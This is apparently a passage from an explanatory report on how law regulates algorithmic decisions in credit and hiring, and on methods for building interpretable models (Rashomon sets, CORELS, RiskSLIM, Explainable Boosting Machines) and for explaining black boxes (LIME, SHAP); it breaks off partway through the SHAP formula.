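European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions. Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October, also applies when a manager makes the final choice. It requires employers to tell each employee in writing about any algorithmic decision system. If the system contributes to decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain its criteria and operating rules (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*).

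New employees must receive this information before they start. Existing employees can ask for it, and the employer must reply within 30 working days and cannot simply cite the law or a collective agreement. Employers owe this duty to employees, so the decree does little for an applicant whom software rejects. Spain's data protection agency has separately told one company that its tool for screening applications needs a risk assessment and genuine human review before launch.

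Rijo puts Uber's fine for breaching the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions, set out in Article 22, at €825 million. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has chosen recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement in 2027.

### Which demands the rules meet

Set against the four demands for transparency, all of these rules provide notice, but only New York's requires employers to publish test results.

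| | Notice | Individual reasons | Access to the model | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | No | No | Yes, selection or scoring rates by group |
| California regulations | Yes | On request | Partly, the parameters behind a person's result | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Partly, the tool's role and the data used | No | No |
| Spain, Royal Decree 723/2026 | Yes, for employees | No | Partly, general criteria and operating rules | No |

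### Employers' objections

Employers complain about the cost of complying, and lawmakers have made some concessions. New York lets several employers rely on one audit of the same tool. This saves money, but the audit the public sees may be based mostly on other companies' applicants. In Colorado, a lender can use its federal credit notice to meet the state's disclosure rules if the notice contains everything the state requires.

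The complaint that these laws have an unclear scope is justified in New York, where *Null Compliance* describes the city's definition as an awkward mixture of technical and organisational features. But a narrower definition can make a law easier to avoid. An employer can escape New York's law by giving a score slightly less weight, and may escape California's by adding a competent reviewer. Adding a reviewer is better for applicants, as long as the review is real. Colorado's broader test is harder to avoid but leaves room for argument about what counts as a trivial factor, so the legislature has authorised the attorney general to publish examples and presumptions. California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), objected that the state's draft regulations conflicted with rights and exemptions already in statute.

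Colorado's Act largely favors businesses on trade secrets. A company can withhold protected information as long as it tells the person that it has done so. The Act has no procedure like the one the CJEU required in Dun & Bradstreet, where a court or regulator sees the disputed material and decides how much to release. But the Act's standard for human review weakens the broadest claims to secrecy. The reviewer must be able to understand the main factors behind a score without seeing the source code or the model's weights, which assumes that a vendor can reveal those factors and still protect its formula.

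## The case for using only interpretable models

The credit, data protection and employment laws described so far let a company use any kind of model, as long as it supplies the notices, reasons or test results they require. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the law should restrict the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful to the models they describe, that interpretable models can usually predict as well as black boxes, and that people can do more with a model they can read.

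### The supposed cost in accuracy

A chart published in 2016 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no numbers and the curve isn't based on an experiment. Rudin uses it to illustrate the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

Her claim is fairly narrow. She calls it a myth that the trade-off *necessarily* exists, and her evidence comes mainly from tabular data. A field such as "number of missed payments" already summarises something relevant to lending, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. She says that with fields like these, tuning one algorithm can make more difference than switching to another. She allows that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but she had not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

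In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which it asked entrants to build a black-box model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation. It performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

### Adding facts and finding errors

A decision-maker often has relevant information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS, for example, doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine its score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If they could see the formula, they would notice the omission.

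A list of inputs would reveal the omission too, but the weights also give a sense of scale, which the judge in Garrett's drug treatment example lacked. Comparing an omitted fact with the weights still takes judgement. If the refused applicant has just had a large pay rise, a loan officer who knows that one late payment lowers the score by 20 points can ask whether the pay rise matters more than that. The officer may get the answer wrong, because income is not on the scorecard.

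Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who can read a model find mistakes in the data behind it. She learned this from a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City's power grid. The records were messy and included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and information about cables from the late nineteenth century. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%.

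The team could, however, show a simple model to the power engineers. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the engineers' comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem. The team then trained new models on the improved data. She reports that this process improved performance significantly, and that the most accurate models the team found used only a few meaningful inputs.

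This is a good reason to distrust comparisons on a fixed dataset, since most real projects can repair their data. But Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and no second team tried the same with a black box and post-hoc explanations. She grants elsewhere that explanations can expose errors too. One neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which described the machine and not the patient. Rudin thinks an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

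### The Rashomon set

Rudin argues that accurate interpretable models should exist in many fields because, as the statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001, many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

The Rashomon set is all the models of a given kind whose accuracy is nearly the best achievable on a dataset. In symbols:

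**R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }**

Here F is the set of all models of the chosen kind, such as all scorecards with three inputs. L(f) is the loss of a model f, for example the share of past cases it gets wrong. L(best) is the lowest loss in F, and θ is the tolerance, which the analyst chooses. The imaginary lender's scorecard misclassified 150 of 1,000 borrowers. If no other scorecard does better and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set defined by the formula contains every scorecard that misclassifies at most 160 borrowers.

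Models in the set can work in very different ways. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained several such models on the data from FICO's competition. They measured how much each model relied on an input by scrambling that input's values and recording how much the model's loss rose.

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
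|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) | 72% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine (a curved boundary between good and bad risks) | 73% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive model with two layers | 74% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The boosted trees relied heavily on the outside risk score, which the additive model hardly used. Someone who studied only one of these models could easily mistake properties of that model for facts about borrowers.

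### Why noise makes the set large

Data are noisy when the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Two borrowers may have identical files, yet one defaults because she loses her job. This noise brings the error rates of good and mediocre models closer together.

Suppose the best model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and a second model about 15%. Chance then reverses one outcome in five. Some correct predictions become wrong and some wrong ones become correct, so a model with an error rate of e now has the rate

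**e′ = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e + ρ(1 − 2e)**

where ρ is the share of outcomes reversed. The first model's error rate rises to 26% and the second's to 29%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three. With a tolerance of four points, the second model was outside the Rashomon set before the noise and is inside it afterwards. The gap also becomes harder to measure. In a sample of 1,000 borrowers, the standard error of the first model's error rate grows from about 0.9 points to 1.4.

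Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, follow the consequences for an analyst in four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss.
2. A model that fits past records well is then more likely to disappoint on new ones.
3. The analyst discovers this by testing on held-back records, and switches to a simpler kind of model.
4. Among the simpler models, a larger fraction is close to the best.

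They call the fraction in the last step the Rashomon ratio. It is larger for simple models because added complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. A decision tree, for instance, is a branching series of questions, and there are far more useless ways to add a level than useful ones. The ratio fell as models became more complex in all 19 datasets the researchers examined. In a separate experiment on 12 datasets, they randomly reversed up to 25% of the outcomes, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large sets of good models is supported more by experiments than by proofs.

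*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes chance as a source of the effect from the limits of a finite dataset, which may be too small to show which of several patterns is real. Better data can reduce the dataset's limits but won't remove the role of chance.

### From a large set to a simple model

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves that a large set of good models contains a simple one under certain conditions, though size alone does not guarantee it. The proof starts with a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class could be scorecards with any decimal weights, and the simpler class could be scorecards with only a few whole-number weights.

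They assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a short distance, δ, meaning that the two make similar predictions. They also assume that a small change in predictions causes only a small change in loss. If the Rashomon set is pictured as a region on a map with room for four separate circles of radius δ, each circle must contain at least one simple model, so the set contains at least four. Similarly, if nobody in a country is more than 10 km from a petrol station, a region with room for four separate circles of that radius has at least four stations. A small or very thin Rashomon set may contain no simple models.

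The researchers tested the idea on 38 public datasets, estimating the Rashomon ratio from a sample of decision trees up to seven levels deep. Where the ratio was largest, five standard algorithms, including the two simplest, performed within about five percentage points of one another. No dataset had both a large ratio and big differences between the algorithms. Developers can therefore try several very different algorithms as an easy test. If the algorithms perform about equally well, it is probably worth searching for an interpretable model that does too.

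### Where the inference can fail

Even the "large" ratios in this experiment were tiny, about one good tree in 10³⁹. If simple models were scattered at random among the complex ones, almost any manageable collection of them would miss the Rashomon set. The argument therefore depends on simple models lying close to good complex ones. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify, and illustrate how the inference fails if the simple models all cluster away from the Rashomon set.

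A wider tolerance also makes the set larger and a simple model easier to find, but it does so by counting less accurate models as good. The experiment used a tolerance of five percentage points, which for the imaginary lender would mean accepting up to 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 borrowers. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a drop of 1–3% in accuracy as typical.

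If the outcomes follow a complicated rule with no noise, the set may be extremely small. Rudin now draws this boundary more clearly than she did in her original paper. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so image recognition is not noisy in her sense, and complex neural networks dominate it. She expects interpretable models to match black boxes on most noisy problems, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime within two years. She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. She thinks Breiman believed that accuracy required complexity because he was comparing black boxes only with linear models and the crude decision trees of his time.

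Others have extended the case beyond tabular data, with some reservations. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, endorse Rudin's position but grant that black boxes are often highly accurate and simple scoring systems may not be accurate enough for complex medical data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a way to narrow the Rashomon set during a language model's training so that the model is interpretable from the start.

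### Equally good models that disagree about a person

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that equally good models can disagree about a person, and this is true of interpretable models too. Suppose a second scorecard is just as accurate overall as the one that gave the refused applicant 400 points, but it gives up to 100 points for debt use instead of 200, and up to 250 for length of credit history instead of 150. If she earns the same proportion of each maximum as before, she gets 170 + 55 + 200 = 425 points and passes. She could check either sum by hand, but the lender cannot tell from the data which scorecard to use.

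Semenova and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in their 2023 paper. If a share *a* of the good models is right about someone, two of those models chosen at random disagree about that person with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). For the earlier applicant whom 70 of 100 models refused, the probability is 42%. The average probability across everyone in the data tended to rise as the researchers added noise, although it stayed about the same in two datasets. Noise that makes it more likely that a simple model is among the good ones can therefore also make individual decisions more arbitrary.

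Rudin sees the disagreement among equally accurate models as an advantage, because an expert can choose the one that is easiest to understand. Rudin and colleagues add that a developer could search these models for the fairest one, and that outsiders could use them to check a company's claim that no fairer model is as accurate. But a lender could also choose the scorecard that turns away the customers it least wants. If the scorecard is public, people can at least see and criticise that choice.

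### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests that selling a black box in that case could count as false advertising. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods were.

The stronger of Cynthia Rudin's two proposed rules would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. It would cover COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, because the formula is secret, even if it is simple. Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests in Broward County about as accurately, so the county would have to stop using COMPAS unless Northpointe published the formula.

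Both rules need someone to judge whether two models are equally accurate. Rudin puts the burden on the organisation that produces the black box, but a company can never prove that no equally good interpretable model exists. It can only report that it failed to find one, and it has little reason to look hard. Rudin complains that researchers tend to tune their own methods carefully and competing ones badly, which creates an illusion of large differences. A vendor reporting under her weaker rule would have a stronger motive to do the same. For example, it could test CART, a 1984 decision tree method that Rudin and colleagues say rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, and truthfully report a poor result.

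The choice of data is just as important. Outsiders need the vendor's records to build a competing model, and those records may have gaps, such as a lender's missing information about the people it refused. A test on 1,000 borrowers usually cannot distinguish a 15% error rate from a 16% one, yet across a million applicants that difference means 10,000 more mistakes. A workable rule would have to set a permitted margin and specify which errors count. It would also need an independent tester with held-back data, since New York's hiring law has shown the risk of letting companies decide whether a duty applies to them.

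Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expert time and computing power, but considers this a smaller burden than the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision. That harm falls on people other than the developer who would do the extra work, such as a prisoner who may spend extra years in prison because his score contains a mistake. This is a good argument for regulation, because the developer would gain little from doing the work voluntarily.

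Vendors would also lose licence fees if anyone could copy their models. Rudin suggests paying them a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, which she thinks would appeal to academics and charitable foundations. A single payment would not cover the constant monitoring that the Wisconsin court said such tools need. Rudin concedes that a rule applied too broadly could discourage companies from work that would benefit society.

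None of the credit, data protection and employment laws described earlier contains either proposal. The US consumer bureau's 2022 circular on complex models, since withdrawn, came fairly close but did not ban black boxes.

Rudin and colleagues have since proposed that interpretable models should be the default for high-stakes decisions where outcomes are noisy and such models have been accurate in tests on similar problems. They would allow exceptions where a black box is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where building an interpretable model is impractical. This version is easier to apply because a regulator could decide once for the whole category of recidivism scores, instead of comparing each product with an alternative that nobody has built.

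A vendor could still claim that it tried to build an interpretable model and failed, but such claims are becoming easier to check. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds almost all of the good small decision trees for a dataset, using a fraction of the time and memory of earlier methods. A regulator with access to the vendor's data could run the search itself.

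## How accurate interpretable models are built

Rudin's proposed rules depend on developers being able to build interpretable models that predict well. This is difficult because one badly chosen rule in a model with three rules affects far more people than one weak branch in a model with thousands. Developers have often relied on shortcuts, such as choosing one rule at a time or fitting an ordinary model and rounding its weights. Newer methods search directly for the best short model, or allow more flexible models while keeping each part simple enough to inspect.

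### Rule lists

The user of a rule list starts at the top and stops at the first if-then rule that applies. Older methods such as CART build lists and trees greedily, picking whichever split helps most at each step and never revising it. An early choice can therefore rule out a better model, and the developer can't tell how far the result falls short of the best one.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe a program called CORELS that finds the best list and proves that no other list beats it. CORELS minimises

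**R = error + λK**

where the error is the share of past cases the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule, which the developer sets.

Suppose the imaginary lender sets λ at 0.01 and has a two-rule list that misclassifies 160 of its 1,000 past borrowers. It considers two candidates for a third rule.

| List | Mistakes | Error | Penalty | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
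| Two rules | 160 | 0.160 | 0.02 | 0.180 |
| With third rule A | 152 | 0.152 | 0.03 | 0.182 |
| With third rule B | 148 | 0.148 | 0.03 | 0.178 |

At this setting, an extra rule has to correct more than 10 mistakes per 1,000 borrowers, or one percentage point. Rule A corrects only eight, so adding it would make R worse and CORELS leaves it out. CORELS includes Rule B, which corrects 12. If the lender halved λ, the threshold would fall to five and the lists would tend to be longer.

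With 1,000 candidate rules and up to 10 rules in a list, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, too many for the program to try them all. The first rule that matches a person determines their prediction, so rules added lower down cannot undo a mistake made higher up. The mistakes of the opening rules, plus their penalty, therefore set a minimum R for every list that begins with them. CORELS uses this minimum to eliminate most of the lists.

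Suppose the best list so far has an R of 0.18, and two opening rules already misclassify 165 borrowers. Every list that starts with those rules has an R of at least 0.185, so the program discards them all. If the two rules misclassify only 155 borrowers, the minimum is 0.175. A third rule would raise it to 0.185, so the program checks the two-rule list but none of its extensions.

Three further shortcuts narrow the search:

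- Each rule must classify at least a share λ of the cases correctly, here 10 borrowers. A list with a weaker rule cannot be the best one.
- The same rules in a different order cover the same people, so the program keeps only the most accurate order. For lists of up to 10 rules, this cuts the number of possibilities by a factor of about 360,000.
- If 30 borrowers have identical records and 12 of them defaulted, any list will get at least 12 of the 30 wrong. The program can count these unavoidable mistakes in advance.

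The shortcut for identical records mattered most on the Broward County data, where many people with the same recorded facts had different outcomes. The full program usually found the best list within seconds and took about a minute to prove it was the best. Without the shortcut, it ran out of memory after more than two hours, before finishing.

This is the three-rule list that CORELS learned from ProPublica's data, which Rudin cites as about as accurate as COMPAS:

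1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no new arrest. Its flaw is easy to see, since it flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A defence lawyer could put that comparison to a judge without hiring an expert.

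The list is proven to be the best only for the training data and the candidate rules, which depended on age bands the researchers chose. The formula also counts a false alarm as no worse than a missed arrest. Partly for that reason, Angelino and colleagues warn against using such models to make policy.

The rules also depend on the training sample. When the researchers trained CORELS on 10 overlapping subsets of the data with λ at 0.005, the second rule in most of the lists covered only ages 21 and 22, and some lists had a fourth rule for ages 23 to 25. The printed list and the four-rule version flag a 23-year-old with two prior offences, but the narrower three-rule version does not.

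The rules were learned from ProPublica's file before Barenstein found that it included too many recidivists. Each rule predicts whatever happened to most of the people it covers, so correcting the file could reverse some predictions.

Hu, Rudin and Seltzer extended the approach to trees in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019). A rule list is a lopsided tree, in which one answer to each question ends the process. In a general tree, further questions can follow either answer, so the questions for young defendants can be completely different from those for old ones. The formula for trees replaces the number of rules with the number of endpoints. There are far more trees than lists of the same depth, so the search is harder.

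### Point scores

A rule list of this kind gives only a yes or no, but many decisions call for a level of risk. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present RiskSLIM, a method that chooses the points for a short score sheet. It minimises

**average log loss + C × (number of inputs used)**

and allows only small whole numbers as points, for example from −5 to 5. Log loss measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit what happened. If a borrower defaults, a prediction of 50% costs 0.69, while a prediction of 5% costs 3.0. C is a penalty for each input, much like λ in CORELS. The model adds the points to a fixed starting value to get a total, s, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

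Ustun and Rudin used the method with Massachusetts General Hospital to predict seizures in intensive care patients from recordings of their brain activity. They had 5,427 recordings and 87 possible inputs, from which RiskSLIM built this score sheet:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any brain-wave pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three specified types of pattern | 1 |
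| Patterns with superimposed fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Previous seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours | Under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | Over 95% |

A patient with previous seizures and brief rhythmic discharges scores 3, which means a 50% risk. Adding this to the starting value of −3 makes s equal 0, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 1). The doctors could also set conditions in advance, so they limited the sheet to six inputs and required the points to agree with medical knowledge. Previous seizures, for instance, could not lower the risk.

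The traditional way to make a scoring sheet is to fit a logistic regression and round its decimal weights to whole numbers. Rounding can erase useful inputs. For example, three weights of 0.4 all become zero, although together they would have added 1.2 to someone's total. On the records of 22,530 released prisoners, plain rounding left one input and predicted new arrests with an AUC of 0.56, while RiskSLIM used five inputs and reached 0.70.

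Developers often try to avoid this by multiplying all the weights until the largest is 5, then rounding. That preserved most of the ranking in the prisoner data, with an AUC of 0.69, but it distorted the probabilities. A total of 1 means a risk of 73%, but multiplying that total by five raises the predicted risk to 99%. The predicted risks differed from the observed rearrest rates by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with about two for RiskSLIM. The AUC barely reflects this error, but a parole board that took the 99% literally would badly overestimate the risk.

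Both versions round each weight separately, although the best whole number for one input depends on the numbers chosen for the others. More careful rounding narrows the gap. Ustun and Rudin also fitted 1,100 regressions, rounded and adjusted each one, and kept the best, which nearly matched RiskSLIM on several datasets. This approach did worse on the simpler seizure score the doctors asked for, which could use at most four inputs and had to meet several other conditions. The best rounded model had an AUC of about 0.75, against 0.80 for RiskSLIM.

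RiskSLIM proves its results differently from CORELS. The log loss forms a smooth bowl when plotted against the weights. A flat plane that touches the bowl from below gives an easily calculated lower limit on the loss. The program adds planes to raise this limit, and the proof is complete when the limit reaches the loss of the best score sheet found. Within 20 minutes, it completed the proof on two of six test datasets. On the others, the remaining gap ranged from about 4% to 28%, so a developer may get a good score sheet without knowing whether it is the best.

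### Additive models and the Explainable Boosting Machine

A score sheet changes abruptly at a few thresholds. An additive model can instead give each input a detailed curve, so that risk might rise slowly with debt at first and steeply later. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released software for a popular version called the Explainable Boosting Machine. Its formula is

**g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)**

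For a loan, E[y] is the predicted probability of default, and g converts it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. β₀ is a starting value, and each fⱼ is the curve for one input. Each pairwise term fᵢⱼ is the combined effect of two inputs beyond their separate curves.

The software learns the curves one at a time. It starts with the same prediction for every borrower and calculates the error for each one. It then fits a very small decision tree to those errors, using only payment history, and adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to the payment history curve. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that the software updates the errors before moving to the next input. After the last input, it returns to the first. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds, with each step adding only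 1% of the correction.

Because the steps are tiny, the software doesn't attribute a pattern shared by several inputs to the first one alone. Each of these trees uses only one input, so the software can add all the payment history trees into a single lookup table. Ordinary boosted trees mix several inputs in each tree, so they can't be condensed this way. To build the pairwise terms, the software looks for the pairs of inputs that explain most of the remaining error.

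Suppose the imaginary lender replaces its scorecard with a model of this kind. Here, higher numbers mean more risk. The refused applicant's file gives these invented values:

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.39 |
| Payment history | −0.10 |
| Debt use | +0.62 |
| Length of credit history | +0.08 |
| Debt use and length together | +0.15 |
| Total | −0.64 |

The starting value alone corresponds to a 20% risk of default. With the other terms, her risk is 1/(1 + e^0.64), or about 35%. Her debt use raises the risk most, and her payment history lowers it slightly. The pairwise term adds 0.15 because heavy debt use on a short credit history is riskier than the two separate curves imply. If the lender has to rank the reasons for her risk estimate, it must decide how to divide that 0.15 between the two inputs, because the formula assigns it to them jointly.

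### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable curves comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a separate rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

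Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low. The team decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might contain others that nobody could see.

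Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model with pairwise terms. The asthma term plainly lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Doctors could delete or redraw a misleading term without changing the others.

The researchers already knew about the asthma problem from the earlier project, so their study does not show how often someone would notice such a mistake without a warning. The other two conditions are better evidence, although recognising them as suspicious took medical knowledge that the model could not provide. Correcting the asthma term will also make the model seem less accurate when tested on past records, even if it is safer to use, because the patients in those records received the extra treatment.

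*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends the same kind of editing in engineering. The developer trains the most accurate additive model available, and then experts prune or extend it, which may reduce its accuracy. The conditions doctors imposed on the seizure score have a similar effect but are set before training. Conditions like these would have prevented the asthma error without revealing that anything was wrong with the data.

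### Replacing pairwise terms with several curves

Pairwise terms make additive models more accurate but harder to read. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the effect of the hour of day was spread over one curve and seven two-way charts. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes giving an input several curves and using only one of them for any prediction. The hour gets one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. The method is called CALM, and its formula is

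**g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ^(r)(xᵢ)**

where r marks the curve that applies, given the values of the other inputs.

The developer first trains a black box to find where an input needs more than one curve. The program then uses a small decision tree for each input to look for conditions, such as "working day", that change the input's effect. It keeps only the trees that add something new and fits the final curves to the original data. The black box plays no part in later predictions, but the method cannot find an interaction that the black box missed.

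Such a model could have one debt use curve for short credit histories and another for long ones. The curve for short histories would include the refused applicant's 0.15, so the lender could give a single figure for debt use. In a study with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from these plots than from charts of pairwise terms.

The simplification has a drawback. If the lender switches debt use curves when the applicant's credit history reaches two years, her predicted risk could jump that day. Someone looking only at the curve for length of history would miss the jump. The researchers mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow.

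### Tabular foundation models that show their contributions

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. A user gives it a table of past cases and a new case, and it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. These models are accurate but opaque, and several groups have tried to make part of the process visible.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a method called TICL³, which first fits one weighted sum to a foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new applicant, it uses the foundation model to find similar past cases and fits a second weighted sum that corrects the first one's errors on those cases. Adding the two sums gives the formula that scores the applicant, so her listed contributions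 add up exactly to her score.

KernelICL, the method in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), shows past cases instead of inputs. Each prediction is a weighted average of those cases' known outcomes. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk is 70%. A loan officer could look up the three files and judge whether they resemble the applicant's. The lender could hardly show the applicant those files, because they belong to other customers.

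In both methods, a person can check the final arithmetic but not how a large neural network chooses similar cases. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their contributions do not explain how an applicant's details affected that choice or the fitted weights. An applicant compared with the wrong people could receive an accurate breakdown of an unreliable score. TICL³ also writes a new formula for every applicant, so the lender has no single scorecard to publish.

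GAMformer, which Miftachov and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. It uses a foundation model to produce the curves of an ordinary additive model in a single step. Anyone can then inspect and use the curves without the network. By the definition used so far, this additive model is interpretable, while TICL³ and KernelICL are black boxes with an interpretable last step.

### How many curves a person can read

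Angelino and colleagues treat 10 rules as a rough upper limit for a readable list, though this is a rule of thumb rather than an experimental result. Additive models have no agreed limit on the number of terms. The 87 inputs in the seizure data could form 3,741 pairs, so a developer seeking slightly more accuracy can easily end up with hundreds of terms.

Whether such a model is still readable depends on the reader's task. A hospital looking for errors like the one about asthma can divide 200 curves among several doctors, since each curve makes sense on its own. This works less well when inputs are correlated, as vaccination and old age were in Lipton's flu example, because the software can include one input's effect in another input's curve.

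It is harder for an applicant to understand her own score. Nori and colleagues suggest sorting the contributions to show which mattered most, but a short list can leave out most of the total. Suppose the five largest of 200 terms together add 1.0 to her log-odds, and the other 195 add an average of 0.01 each. The 195 smaller terms then add 1.95 in total, nearly twice as much as the top five. She could check the sum with a spreadsheet, but a brief statement of reasons could not account for it.

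Someone who wants to predict without a computer how the model will treat a new case needs something closer to the three-rule list. A patient team of experts can inspect a model with hundreds of curves, but most of the people it scores could not follow it. A law that required interpretable models without limiting their size would let the vendor choose which of these kinds to use.

A disclosure rule would have to specify which parts of a model the vendor must show. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), Explainable Boosting Machines can include terms that combine three inputs, but the software's overview charts leave those terms out. A reviewer who approved every chart could therefore still miss part of the model.

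## The case for explaining black boxes after the fact

Some developers build the best interpretable model they can and still find that a black box predicts better. Supporters of post-hoc explanation think these developers should use the black box and give each person a separate explanation of its output. A lender or hospital then gives up no accuracy, and the vendor does not have to publish its formula. Several popular explanation methods only need to run the model on chosen inputs, so they work equally well on a neural network and a secret scorecard.

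Explanations can also expose faults that accuracy tests miss. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. Explanations of its predictions showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of the posts containing it were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so the accuracy test could not reveal the fault.

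### LIME

Ribeiro and his co-authors used a method of their own, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes no attempt to describe the whole model, only how the model behaves near one case. Suppose the imaginary lender replaces its scorecard with a neural network, which also refuses the applicant. LIME would explain the refusal in four steps:

1. Create many altered copies of her file, with different debts, payment records and so on.
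2. Run the neural network on every copy.
3. Give the copies most like her real file the most weight.
4. Fit a short weighted sum that imitates the network's outputs on the weighted copies.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

**L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)**

where f is the black box and π is the weight given to each copy. L measures how badly g imitates f on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of inputs.

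A weight of this kind is a slope that measures how much the output would change if the input changed a little, which may differ from how much the input contributed. Suppose the network's estimate of risk climbs steeply as debt use goes from 50% to 80% of the credit limit and then levels off. For an applicant at 95%, small changes in debt make no difference, so LIME could give debt use a weight near zero even though she was refused because of heavy debt. If the analyst treated more distant copies as near, the weight would rise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

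### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The method comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The share of input i is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

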